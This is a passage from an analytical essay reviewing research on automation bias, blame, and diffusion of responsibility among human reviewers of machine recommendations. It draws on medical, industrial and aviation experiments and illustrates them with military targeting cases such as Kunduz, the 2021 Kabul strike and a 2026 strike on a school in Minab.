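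That question was flawed. It asked people whether they had checked the dashboard *because* they felt responsible, and some may have reported checking that their recorded clicks did not show. With about 31 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier flight-simulator research in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias.

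People who feel responsible may check a machine's advice only when they also have some idea of what could be wrong with it. An analyst could accept full responsibility for the strike on the warehouse and still not open the daytime image because she sees no reason to doubt the 91 per cent.

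## Whom observers blame when a machine's advice was followed

An analyst who approves a recommended target may also wonder how other people will judge her if it turns out to be a clinic. If they would blame her less for agreeing with the software than for overruling it, she has a reason to agree that is unrelated to what is in the building.

### Delegating to a machine or a person

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, let people express their judgement with money. At a German university, 149 participants each solved ten visual logic puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a stranger's bonus. The delegate was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers made the algorithm err as often as the people in the room and showed participants its record, so nobody had reason to think it better or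 worse than a person.

The stranger could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to €4, and set an amount for each possible choice and outcome before learning what had happened. These are the average adjustments for cases where the stranger lost the bonus.

| Available delegate | Decider used own answers | Decider delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Algorithm | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

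On average, people were rewarded even after a failure. Those who had delegated to the algorithm got about 45 cents more than those who had relied on themselves, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to a person made no significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

Their evidence for this is thin. They tested each row of the table separately, but the conclusion depends on the difference between the rows. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Strangers also gave about 32 cents more for delegating to the algorithm when the outcome was good, although that difference was not significant. Some of the apparent leniency may therefore be approval of using the algorithm, whatever the outcome.

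The delegators also never saw the answers they relied on, so they resemble a commander who orders staff to use a targeting system more than an analyst who reviews its recommendations.

### Blame for cancelling a strike

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2019) had respondents read about a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone that could launch a missile at a terrorist compound or cancel the strike. Launching risked killing a child, and cancelling risked a terrorist attack. Among respondents willing to judge a machine morally, more than 80 per cent thought the agent should launch, whether it was a human or a machine.

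Blame was less uniform. Respondents blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but did not blame the machines more for cancelling. The researchers attribute this to people seeing a pilot as part of a chain of command. Superiors had approved the strike, which helps justify launching and makes cancelling look like disobedience. People are less likely to think of a machine as having superiors.

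The machines in these scenarios made the decision themselves, so nobody could follow or reject their advice. But the result suggests that observers could blame an analyst for turning down a target her commander expects to strike, even if no software were involved.

### Doctors who overrule the machine

The best experiments on accepting and rejecting advice come from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) analysed the answers of 1,356 American adults who read about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

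In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American and German adults. They also included German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Higher ratings mean less blame.

| What the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
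|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Both teams compare accepting the AI's advice with rejecting it, but a doctor who rejects the advice also gives a different dose. Holding the dose constant shows the effect of the advice more clearly. In the 2020 sample, doctors were rated 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose raised ratings by only 0.68 points, whatever the AI had advised, so agreement with the AI protected doctors more than following established medical practice did.

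The benefit of the AI's agreement had fallen to 0.42 points among American adults by 2023. This may be because people had become less impressed by medical AI, or because the later survey asked them to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit. In all four samples, the doctor who gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice got the lowest rating.

These experiments included no doctor working without AI, so they can't show whether having the advice makes doctors better or worse off overall. Research on radiologists suggests it can make them worse off. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 participants judged a hypothetical malpractice case and considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality that the AI had found. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, says this could be worse for the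 radiologist than missing it without AI.

Penn State reports that the same team also found mock jurors less inclined to hold the radiologist liable if they knew the AI's error rates. This makes sense because overruling a system looks less reckless to someone who knows how often it is wrong. Few people outside a strike cell would know the error rate of a targeting system.

### How much blame the machine takes

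Observers can also blame the machine. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that gave spoken instructions or vibrated the steering wheel. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant from −100 to 100.

After a crash, observers rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower if the assistant was active than if it was inactive. They rated the active assistant's responsibility 47 points higher than the inactive one's, but still 68 points below the driver's. When the driver avoided a crash, they held the driver and the active assistant about equally responsible. The assistant therefore got much more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one.

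Longin and colleagues found no significant effect on the driver's rating in a follow-up with an ordinary warning device. They conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with simpler tools. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than they suggest, because the driver's rating still fell by 17 points with the ordinary device, and their confidence interval for this fall, roughly 6 to 29 points, excludes zero.

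People who blame a machine may still blame its developers and users. In three studies with 1,153 participants, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (*Blaming Humans and Machines*, 2023) asked how much blame an AI system, its developers and its users deserved for a harmful decision. Participants blamed both developers and users heavily. How much they blamed the system depended mainly on whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all. Those who thought it could blamed the system about as much as they blamed the people.

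A simple explanation of the system's decision made no difference to blame unless it was plainly discriminatory, in which case participants blamed developers and users more. They also blamed users more when they thought the decision was more harmful. An analyst who approves a strike that kills eleven patients should therefore not expect much protection from blame, even if the system explained its 91 per cent figure.

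Observers may blame a reviewer less if the job is only to confirm the machine's advice. In the legal scenarios in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026), the human reviewer's rated responsibility fell as the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76 out of 7. In the scenario with the most AI involvement, the AI was rated more responsible than the reviewer. But that reviewer's role was mainly to look for obvious procedural errors, and observers might be much harsher on someone who was supposed to examine the evidence and didn't.

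### When following bad advice is the safer choice

Suppose a doctor regularly has to choose between an AI's dose and her own. Following the AI harms the patient in 10 per cent of these cases, and overruling it does so in 5 per cent. Observers assign one unit of blame for harm after following and three for harm after overruling. The doctor's expected blame is the chance of harm multiplied by the blame that harm would bring:

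- Following: 0.10 × 1 = 0.10
- Overruling: 0.05 × 3 = 0.15

Following the AI harms twice as many patients, but it is the better choice for a doctor who wants to avoid blame. This holds whenever the ratio between the two amounts of blame (here 3) is greater than the ratio between the two error rates (here 2).

These numbers are invented, and Tobia's ratings can't replace them, because a decision rated 3 is not twice as blameworthy as one rated 6. But Tobia and colleagues also distinguish the chance of harm from the chance of liability once harm occurs. They advise that a doctor who is extremely confident the AI is wrong should give the danger to the patient more weight than the legal incentive to agree.

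The warehouse case is slightly different because approving the strike is wrong if civilians are using the building, and rejecting it is wrong if the building is only a rocket store. The two chances of error therefore add up to 100 per cent. Say the analyst who saw people queuing outside thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that civilians use the building. With the same amounts of blame, her expected blame is 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 for approving and 0.40 × 3 = 1.20 for rejecting. To protect herself from blame, she should approve a strike that she thinks will probably hit civilians, and reject it only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that they are there.

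If a wrongful strike brought three units of blame and a missed rocket store only one, she should reject the target whenever the chance that it is a clinic exceeds 25 per cent. Dead patients cause more outrage than an intact warehouse, which may make this ratio more realistic, but an error brings blame only if somebody discovers it and traces it to her. People outside the armed forces may never learn who nominated the clinic, or even that it was a clinic. Her superiors can see every rejection the same day and may hold it against her before anyone knows whether she was right, especially if she has a quota.

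It is less clear that people behave this way. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that soldiers who can blame their technological aids will take less care. Feier's participants, however, were not significantly more likely to delegate to an algorithm (56 per cent) than to a person (46 per cent). They were more likely to delegate if they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which suggests that they were trying to get the stranger the bonus. But each made the choice only once, without being told how strangers would react. Staff who have seen a colleague get into trouble for overruling a system would have a much better idea of what to expect.

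### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes what looks like the opposite pattern. She argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can take the blame for the machine and so protect the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and was draining cooling water, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Newspapers blamed human error. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but had chosen to keep the reactor running.

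Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly an aircraft that they mostly just monitored. They failed to recover from a stall. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

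In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's own emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. *Bad, mad, and cooked* reports that the car alerted the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame, since police believed she had been streaming a television show. But Uber had assigned her alone to monitor a car that rarely needed her to intervene, a task people are known to do badly.

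None of these operators got into trouble for approving a machine's recommendation. At Three Mile Island the operators overrode the automation, so that case illustrates the danger of overruling a machine. The Uber driver comes closest to following one, because she let it carry on. A control-room operator who obeys a highly reliable alert, as at the cheese factory, is a clearer case. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) found that managers and other outsiders held such an operator much more responsible than a score of 0 would suggest. Their judgment was not necessarily unfair, since the score doesn't account for how carefully the operator checked.

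### Why both patterns can occur together

The experiments and Elish's cases use different standards of comparison. Longin's participants blamed a driver with an active AI less than a driver without one. Elish compares the blame people receive with the control they had, and by that standard even reduced blame could be too much. Longin's participants still held the driver far more responsible than the AI after the crash, so an operator can be blamed less because a machine was involved and still take most of the blame.

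Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, when journalists need a cause before investigators have found one. They are also more likely when the technology worked as designed and the operator had some sign of trouble. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated no dose. The technicians could not have known. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had found fault with the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

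By these criteria, the analyst is more likely to be blamed than the pilot. If the system gives the warehouse 91 per cent and the building turns out to be a clinic, the system has not malfunctioned, because some nominations with that score will be wrong. The analyst also had access to the daytime image of the queue. The pilot, who had only coordinates and a description, is more like the Therac-25 technician.

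Armed forces can also describe a strike in a way that blames nobody. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) notes that the United States called a 2015 strike that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility a "tragic incident", and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians a "tragic mistake". Crootof blames the institution, which Tobia's and Longin's participants could not do because they were judging a single doctor or driver.

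Those doctors and drivers were also fictional, and the harshest penalty Feier's participants could impose was €4. Cases with real consequences are starting to appear in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, relays a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. People harmed by a strike have no close equivalent to a patient's ability to sue a doctor.

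Rank is also missing from this evidence. Surveys of the public can't fill the gap, even when they concern drone operators whose mistakes kill civilians, as in the experiments in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025). An operator's superiors, not the public, decide who gets promoted, and they may have ordered the operator to use the system. Blaming the operator for following the system would invite questions about that order, but blaming the operator for overruling it would not.

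## Why several reviewers can catch fewer errors than one

An analyst who fears blame for rejecting a target may leave the rejection to a later reviewer. Armed forces also rely on later reviewers, adding them so that a second person can catch what the first misses. This works only if reviewers keep checking properly when they know that others are checking too, and if they don't all rely on the same faulty information.

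### What each extra reviewer adds

If each of *n* reviewers independently catches an error with probability *q*, they all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, by the same reasoning as for Darley and Latané's bystanders. Engineers use the same formula for backup components. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, give the example of a component that fails one time in ten. Two independent components fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand.

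The table applies the formula to reviewers who each catch 80 per cent of errors when they work properly.

| Reviewers | Errors missed if reviewers are independent | Errors missed if 10% are invisible to everyone | Catch rate per person at which the group only matches one good reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% | 80% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 28% |

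Three reviewers can catch fewer errors than one if they rely on one another and each makes less effort. Suppose one reviewer at full effort catches 80 per cent of errors and misses 20 per cent. If three reviewers each catch only 40 per cent, together they miss 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent. Each has to become about half as effective before the group does worse than one person. If each still catches 60 per cent, together they miss 6.4 per cent, which is much better than one reviewer at full effort but eight times the 0.8 per cent that all three would miss at full effort.

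But if 10 per cent of errors lie in a source that no reviewer questions, three good reviewers miss all of those and 0.8 per cent of the rest, or about 10.7 per cent of all errors (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008). That is still fewer than one reviewer would miss, but adding more reviewers can't bring the figure below 10 per cent.

In these formulas, *n* is the number of people who might catch a particular error, which can be far smaller than the number of signatures. In the warehouse case, if the commander doesn't request vetting, there may be nobody after the analyst whose job is to catch the error that would kill the patients.

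### When every reviewer relies on the same source

A common-cause error defeats several checks at once because they rely on the same source. Engineers have long struggled with the equivalent problem in machines, which they often call common-mode failure. In *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, Watson and Edwards (1979) noted that it is generally difficult to assess how much such failures reduce the reliability of safety systems with backups. The aviation industry, for example, once considered the failure of all four engines on one flight so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet in flight.

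The target folder could have the same effect as the ash, because everyone who relies on it could do their own job well and still approve the strike. A less skilled reviewer who looked at the daytime image of people queuing could help far more than another reviewer with the same folder, who would add little.

Using a second program to check the first has a similar limit. Neural networks trained separately for the same image-recognition task can still make errors on the same images. Giving the networks data from different sensors reduces this overlap more efficiently, though it does not remove it.

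### The volunteer's dilemma

Reviewers might also check less because checking is a chore that somebody else could do. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* people can check, which takes effort *c*. If at least one of them does, everyone gets a benefit *b*, which is greater than *c*. Nobody can see what the others do.

A person working alone always checks, because *b* is greater than *c*. In a group, each would rather that somebody else did it. Suppose everyone skips the check with the same probability *s*. This is stable only if checking and skipping are equally good for each person:

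b − c = b(1 − sⁿ⁻¹)

The left side is what a person gets by checking. The right side is the benefit multiplied by the chance that at least one of the other *n* − 1 people checks. Solving for *s* gives (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody checks is sⁿ, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If checking costs a fifth of what it is worth, the results are:

| Reviewers | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
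|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks approaches 20 per cent. Darley and Latané's subjects did slightly better than this pattern, since the victim was about as likely to get help in time from five bystanders as from one.

People in the model feel just as responsible in a larger group, but they skip the check because they correctly judge that somebody else will probably do it. Less checking in larger groups is therefore weak evidence that responsibility has diffused, unless researchers also measure how responsible people feel.

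The game also has stable outcomes in which one person always checks and the rest never do. A clear assignment of duties could produce one of these, so the dilemma is worst where duties overlap and each reviewer could reasonably think a check is someone else's job.

A review chain also differs from the volunteer's dilemma because people act in order. If each reviewer could see how carefully the earlier ones had worked, the last person able to check would see that nobody else had and would do it, because the check is worth the effort. The earlier reviewers could foresee this and skip theirs. Somebody would catch the error, but the whole chain would amount to one check, by the person who probably had the least time for it. In practice, the lawyer sees that the analyst has signed but not whether she opened the images, so the lawyer knows no more about her effort than if they had decided at the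 same moment. A sequential chain resembles the volunteer's dilemma only when effort is hidden in this way.

### Who could have stopped it

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, also study chains of decisions, but they focus on people's power to prevent an outcome rather than their effort or feelings. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if that person had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. In their terms, a decision procedure allows diffusion if two or more people can be responsible for the same bad outcome, and it has a gap if a bad outcome can occur with nobody responsible.

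In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, two factories stand beside a river, and the fish die only if both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish by itself, so both are responsible. The same is true of a strike that any reviewer can veto. Everyone who approves the warehouse as a target could have stopped the strike, and each can point to the others. Jiang and Naumov show that making people act one after another cannot remove diffusion of responsibility that would exist if they all acted at once.

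Their example of a gap is clemency for a death row prisoner in American states where a board and the governor must both support it. Suppose the board refuses and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent. The governor could not overrule the board, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused. Neither is responsible on this definition. An armed force would create the same gap if two offices had to agree before a target came off the list.

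Jiang and Naumov also prove that testing decision procedures for diffusion or gaps is computationally hard in general. This hardly matters for a strike, because six reviewers who each say yes or no can produce only 64 combinations. A bigger limitation is that the definition leaves out what each person knew. Under it, a pilot who had only coordinates and an analyst who saw the queue are equally responsible if each could have refused.

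### Sagan's nuclear guards

The best-known argument that extra checks can backfire comes from nuclear security. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could increase the danger. A larger force is more likely to include someone who is secretly helping the attackers, and that one person could defeat the whole force. Guards may also shirk if they expect colleagues to do the work, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

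Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model. A lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everybody's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on this subtraction. Bunn proposed that each additional guard might instead multiply everybody's effectiveness by 0.85. Putting both versions into the redundancy formula gives these chances that the force succeeds:

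| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under the subtraction model, five guards are worse than one and six are useless, while under the multiplication model, extra guards soon stop helping but do little harm. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think everyone stops working. Bunn also notes that there were no public data on how much effectiveness actually falls as guards are added.

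In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security system using Sagan's hypotheses. Adding guards could reduce security because of common-mode errors, while shirking mainly wasted effort and worsened the effect of those errors. The simulation can show what follows from the hypotheses, but not how strong each effect is at a real power plant.

In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) objected that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security. The formula does seem a poor fit for guards, because several guards who would each lose alone might win a fight together. Bunn similarly argues that guards who expect to be outgunned may run away, so adding more guards could make each of them more effective. The formula suits reviewers better, because one person who notices the clinic can be enough to stop the strike.

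### How much people cut back

In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams reviewed 78 studies of social loafing, the drop in individual effort on a shared task, and found it across many kinds of work. They argued that people try hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to produce something they value. People loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contributions, when they expect a co-worker to do well, and when their contributions duplicate those of others.

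A reviewer who signs off after a well-regarded targeting system has recommended a strike may be in all of these situations. But people also loaf more when they see little value in the task, and most reviewers presumably care a great deal about not killing patients.

*Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment in which 140 people brainstormed in 32 teams. People loafed more in larger and more dispersed teams, and diffusion of responsibility, blaming others and dehumanisation helped to explain why. Brainstorming is very different from checking someone else's work for errors, so the result may not apply to reviewers.

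The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, with their coauthor Burdick, used simulated flights to test whether two people check an automated aid better than one. The aid announced most events and told participants what to do, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants could always check it against accurate instruments. The study compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals. Mosier and colleagues also found the problem in crews of professional pilots.

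Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions did not reliably reduce errors either. Only training about automation bias itself helped, cutting the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59. The training did not reduce the number of missed events.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 39 people used the aid alone. Those who thought it was there to take over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. This is some of the most direct evidence that people who hand responsibility to a machine check less carefully. But it is a correlation, and people who had relied heavily on the aid might have adopted this view afterwards to explain what they had done.

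The crew experiment can't show whether each member of a pair put in less effort, because the researchers did not record who checked what. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, which may have distracted them.

### Two people watching the same machine

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin recorded every check people made on an automated system in simulations of a chemical plant. People checked less when they believed a partner was monitoring the system too (Domeinski et al., 2007; Manzey et al., 2013). But people working alone checked almost everything, so a pair could hardly have done better.

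Cymek, Jahn and Manzey compared how people check an automated system alone and with a partner. Thirty-six participants, all but one of them students, watched the system diagnose problems in reaction chambers. They could verify each diagnosis by opening the raw data, while also handling two other tasks. Half worked alone. The others worked beside a partner who monitored the same system, and the researchers told them that only the team's performance would count.

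| | Full checks out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 |
| Person with a partner | 85 |
| Both partners together, counting each diagnosis once | 125 |

People with a partner checked about a quarter less than people working alone. The pair's total was not significantly higher than one person's, so Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person.

The figures support a milder conclusion, because pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked, compared with 32 for people working alone, and a study this small could easily miss a real improvement of that size. The redundancy formula gives a rough estimate of how much loafing reduced checking. Two independent people who each checked as often as those working alone would between them have checked about 137 of the 144 diagnoses. If they had each checked only as often as the partners did, the total would have been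 about 120, close to the actual 125. The shortfall therefore came mostly from lower effort, not from partners happening to check the same items.

The two groups reported similar motivation and felt similarly liable for the task. Those with partners were much less likely to agree that they were *solely* responsible, and they were in fact sharing the task. They seem to have checked less without feeling that the job mattered less. The gap in checking also widened over the 48 minutes, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less.

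The automation never failed in that experiment, so there were no failures to miss. In Cymek's later *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people with a partner each found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the team again did no better than one person.

A second reviewer can still help when each person's detection rate drops by 25 per cent. If one person working alone catches half of all errors, two people who each catch 37.5 per cent will together catch 61 per cent. If one person alone catches 90 per cent, each member of a pair catches 67.5 per cent, and together they catch just over 89 per cent. Under the formula, loafing of this size makes a pair worse than one person only if that person would catch more than about 89 per cent of errors alone. Pairing a colleague with a very careful reviewer may therefore be the worst use of the colleague's time.

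Cymek also told some pairs to expect feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. These people checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and as a team they did better than one person. This is the clearest of the monitoring results in which a second person helped. It also suggests that many partners could have kept checking but lacked a reason to.

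### Inspecting after a colleague or a robot

In those experiments the partners worked at the same time, but a reviewer in a strike usually sees what someone else has already concluded. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had people check the quality of chemical products in sequence, one person after the other. People who went second and saw that the first person was making almost no errors checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

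Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, made a robot the first of two reviewers. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The other half saw red marks where a robotic arm had supposedly found defects, and were told to correct its mistakes. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and missed five in the last quarter. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

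The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests, because that value seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.06. The experiment also had no group working after a human colleague, so it can't separate social loafing from automation bias. The robot had made 72 correct marks in a row, so students had good reason to believe that it missed nothing.

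Students in both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each image, spent about the same time on it and reported feeling responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those working with the robot looked at the defects without noticing them. If that is right, a record of how long an analyst kept the daytime image on her screen would not show whether she had paid attention to it.

A student and the robot together still missed far fewer defects than a student alone. The robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students working with it, though less attentive, caught two thirds of the five it had missed. If they left its correct marks in place, the two together missed fewer than two defects, while students working alone missed about a fifth of the total. The researchers had scripted the robot's accuracy, so this comparison doesn't show how real inspection robots would perform.

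*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, a review by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, uses "algorithmic loafing" to mean following machine recommendations without thinking about them. The term suggests that the effect is social, which the robot experiment could not establish.

### Double-checking in hospitals and on railways

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient gets it. But *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, found insufficient evidence that this led to fewer errors than a check by one nurse.

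One reason is that few double checks are independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes a study by Westbrook and colleagues in which observers found that nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90 per cent of the time, but only about 1 per cent of checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second. These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce errors.

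People can also keep following the rule after they stop believing in it. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, calls such checks "performative at best". Nurses were short of time and already knew the drugs and the patients. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". By the same reasoning, reviewers would keep the warehouse on a target list long after the militia had left.

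Experienced staff can be good at finding errors and still neglect the formal check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants identified or avoided a median of six of eight errors and hazards, but completed a median of only one of the seven double-check steps.

Some hospital results are more encouraging. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of omitted doses by 30 per cent. Unless staff chose at random which prescriptions to double-check, other differences between the prescriptions could explain part of the reduction. A missing dose may also be easier to notice than a wrong one.

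*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found only nine studies outside healthcare, and two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Two of the nine concerned aviation and three concerned chemical manufacturing, so some are probably the same experiments described above. The results are also averages under particular instructions, and Cymek's pairs who expected individual feedback show how much instructions can matter.

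How the two people work together also seems to matter. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people look for misrouted trains in pairs. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. In an independent drug check, the second nurse works from the original order and sees the first nurse's result only afterwards. In the warehouse case, the second reviewer would examine recent images before seeing the 91 per cent.

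Participants in the rail task were also more accurate when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine them. Confirming that the warehouse's coordinates agree in two documents only takes matching, but a second reviewer would be most useful for analysis, such as working out whether the lorries that arrive at night are bringing rockets or medicine.

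## Strikes in which each layer relied on another

Investigations of real strikes can't vary one condition at a time as these experiments did, but they cover whole review chains in which lives were at stake. Investigators mostly establish what people knew and did, and seldom how responsible anyone felt, so readers have to infer diffusion from conduct. The best sign is someone who had a doubt or could easily have checked, but left it to somebody else. An error that several layers made from a shared cause is much weaker evidence, because people who felt fully responsible could have made it too.

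### Failures without a machine's recommendation

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook, an army officer who studied organisations, reconstructed the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", meaning he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as agreement about the type. The fighters had also queried the helicopters electronically and received no friendly reply, partly because the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone.

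Controllers aboard an AWACS radar aircraft had tracked the Black Hawks earlier that morning, and any of them could have warned the pilots. Snook attributes their silence partly to diffusion of responsibility. One controller handled aircraft outside the zone and another those inside it. The helicopters had crossed into the zone but stayed on the outside frequency, so each controller could regard them as the other's job. This is a fairly strong case for diffusion, because the crew had information that the pilots lacked. But mountains had hidden the helicopters from radar for part of the flight, and some of the crew may have lost track of them.

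An American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour on 3 October 2015, killing 42 people. Its crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. According to the US military's investigation, the crew had taken off early, without the no-strike list loaded, to help troops on the ground. When the aircraft's targeting system placed the coordinates in an empty field, the crew searched nearby for a building that matched the description and settled on the hospital. The ground commander who authorised the attack could not see either building.

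About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had the no-strike list and could have stopped the attack, but they did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. They may have trusted the crew to know what it was looking at, and the crew may have taken their silence as clearance. That would be diffusion of responsibility, but they had so little time that haste explains the failure about as well.

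Before the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021, a strike cell had intelligence that Islamic State would use a white Toyota in an attack. The cell followed one for about eight hours, mistook the driver's water containers for explosives, and killed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. The cell's members interpreted each new observation as the behaviour of a bomber, so watching longer made them more confident but no more likely to be right.

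### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press, in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, describes teachers phoning parents to collect their children after bombs began falling on Tehran. The school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base. It had once been part of the base but had been separate and fenced off for more than a decade.

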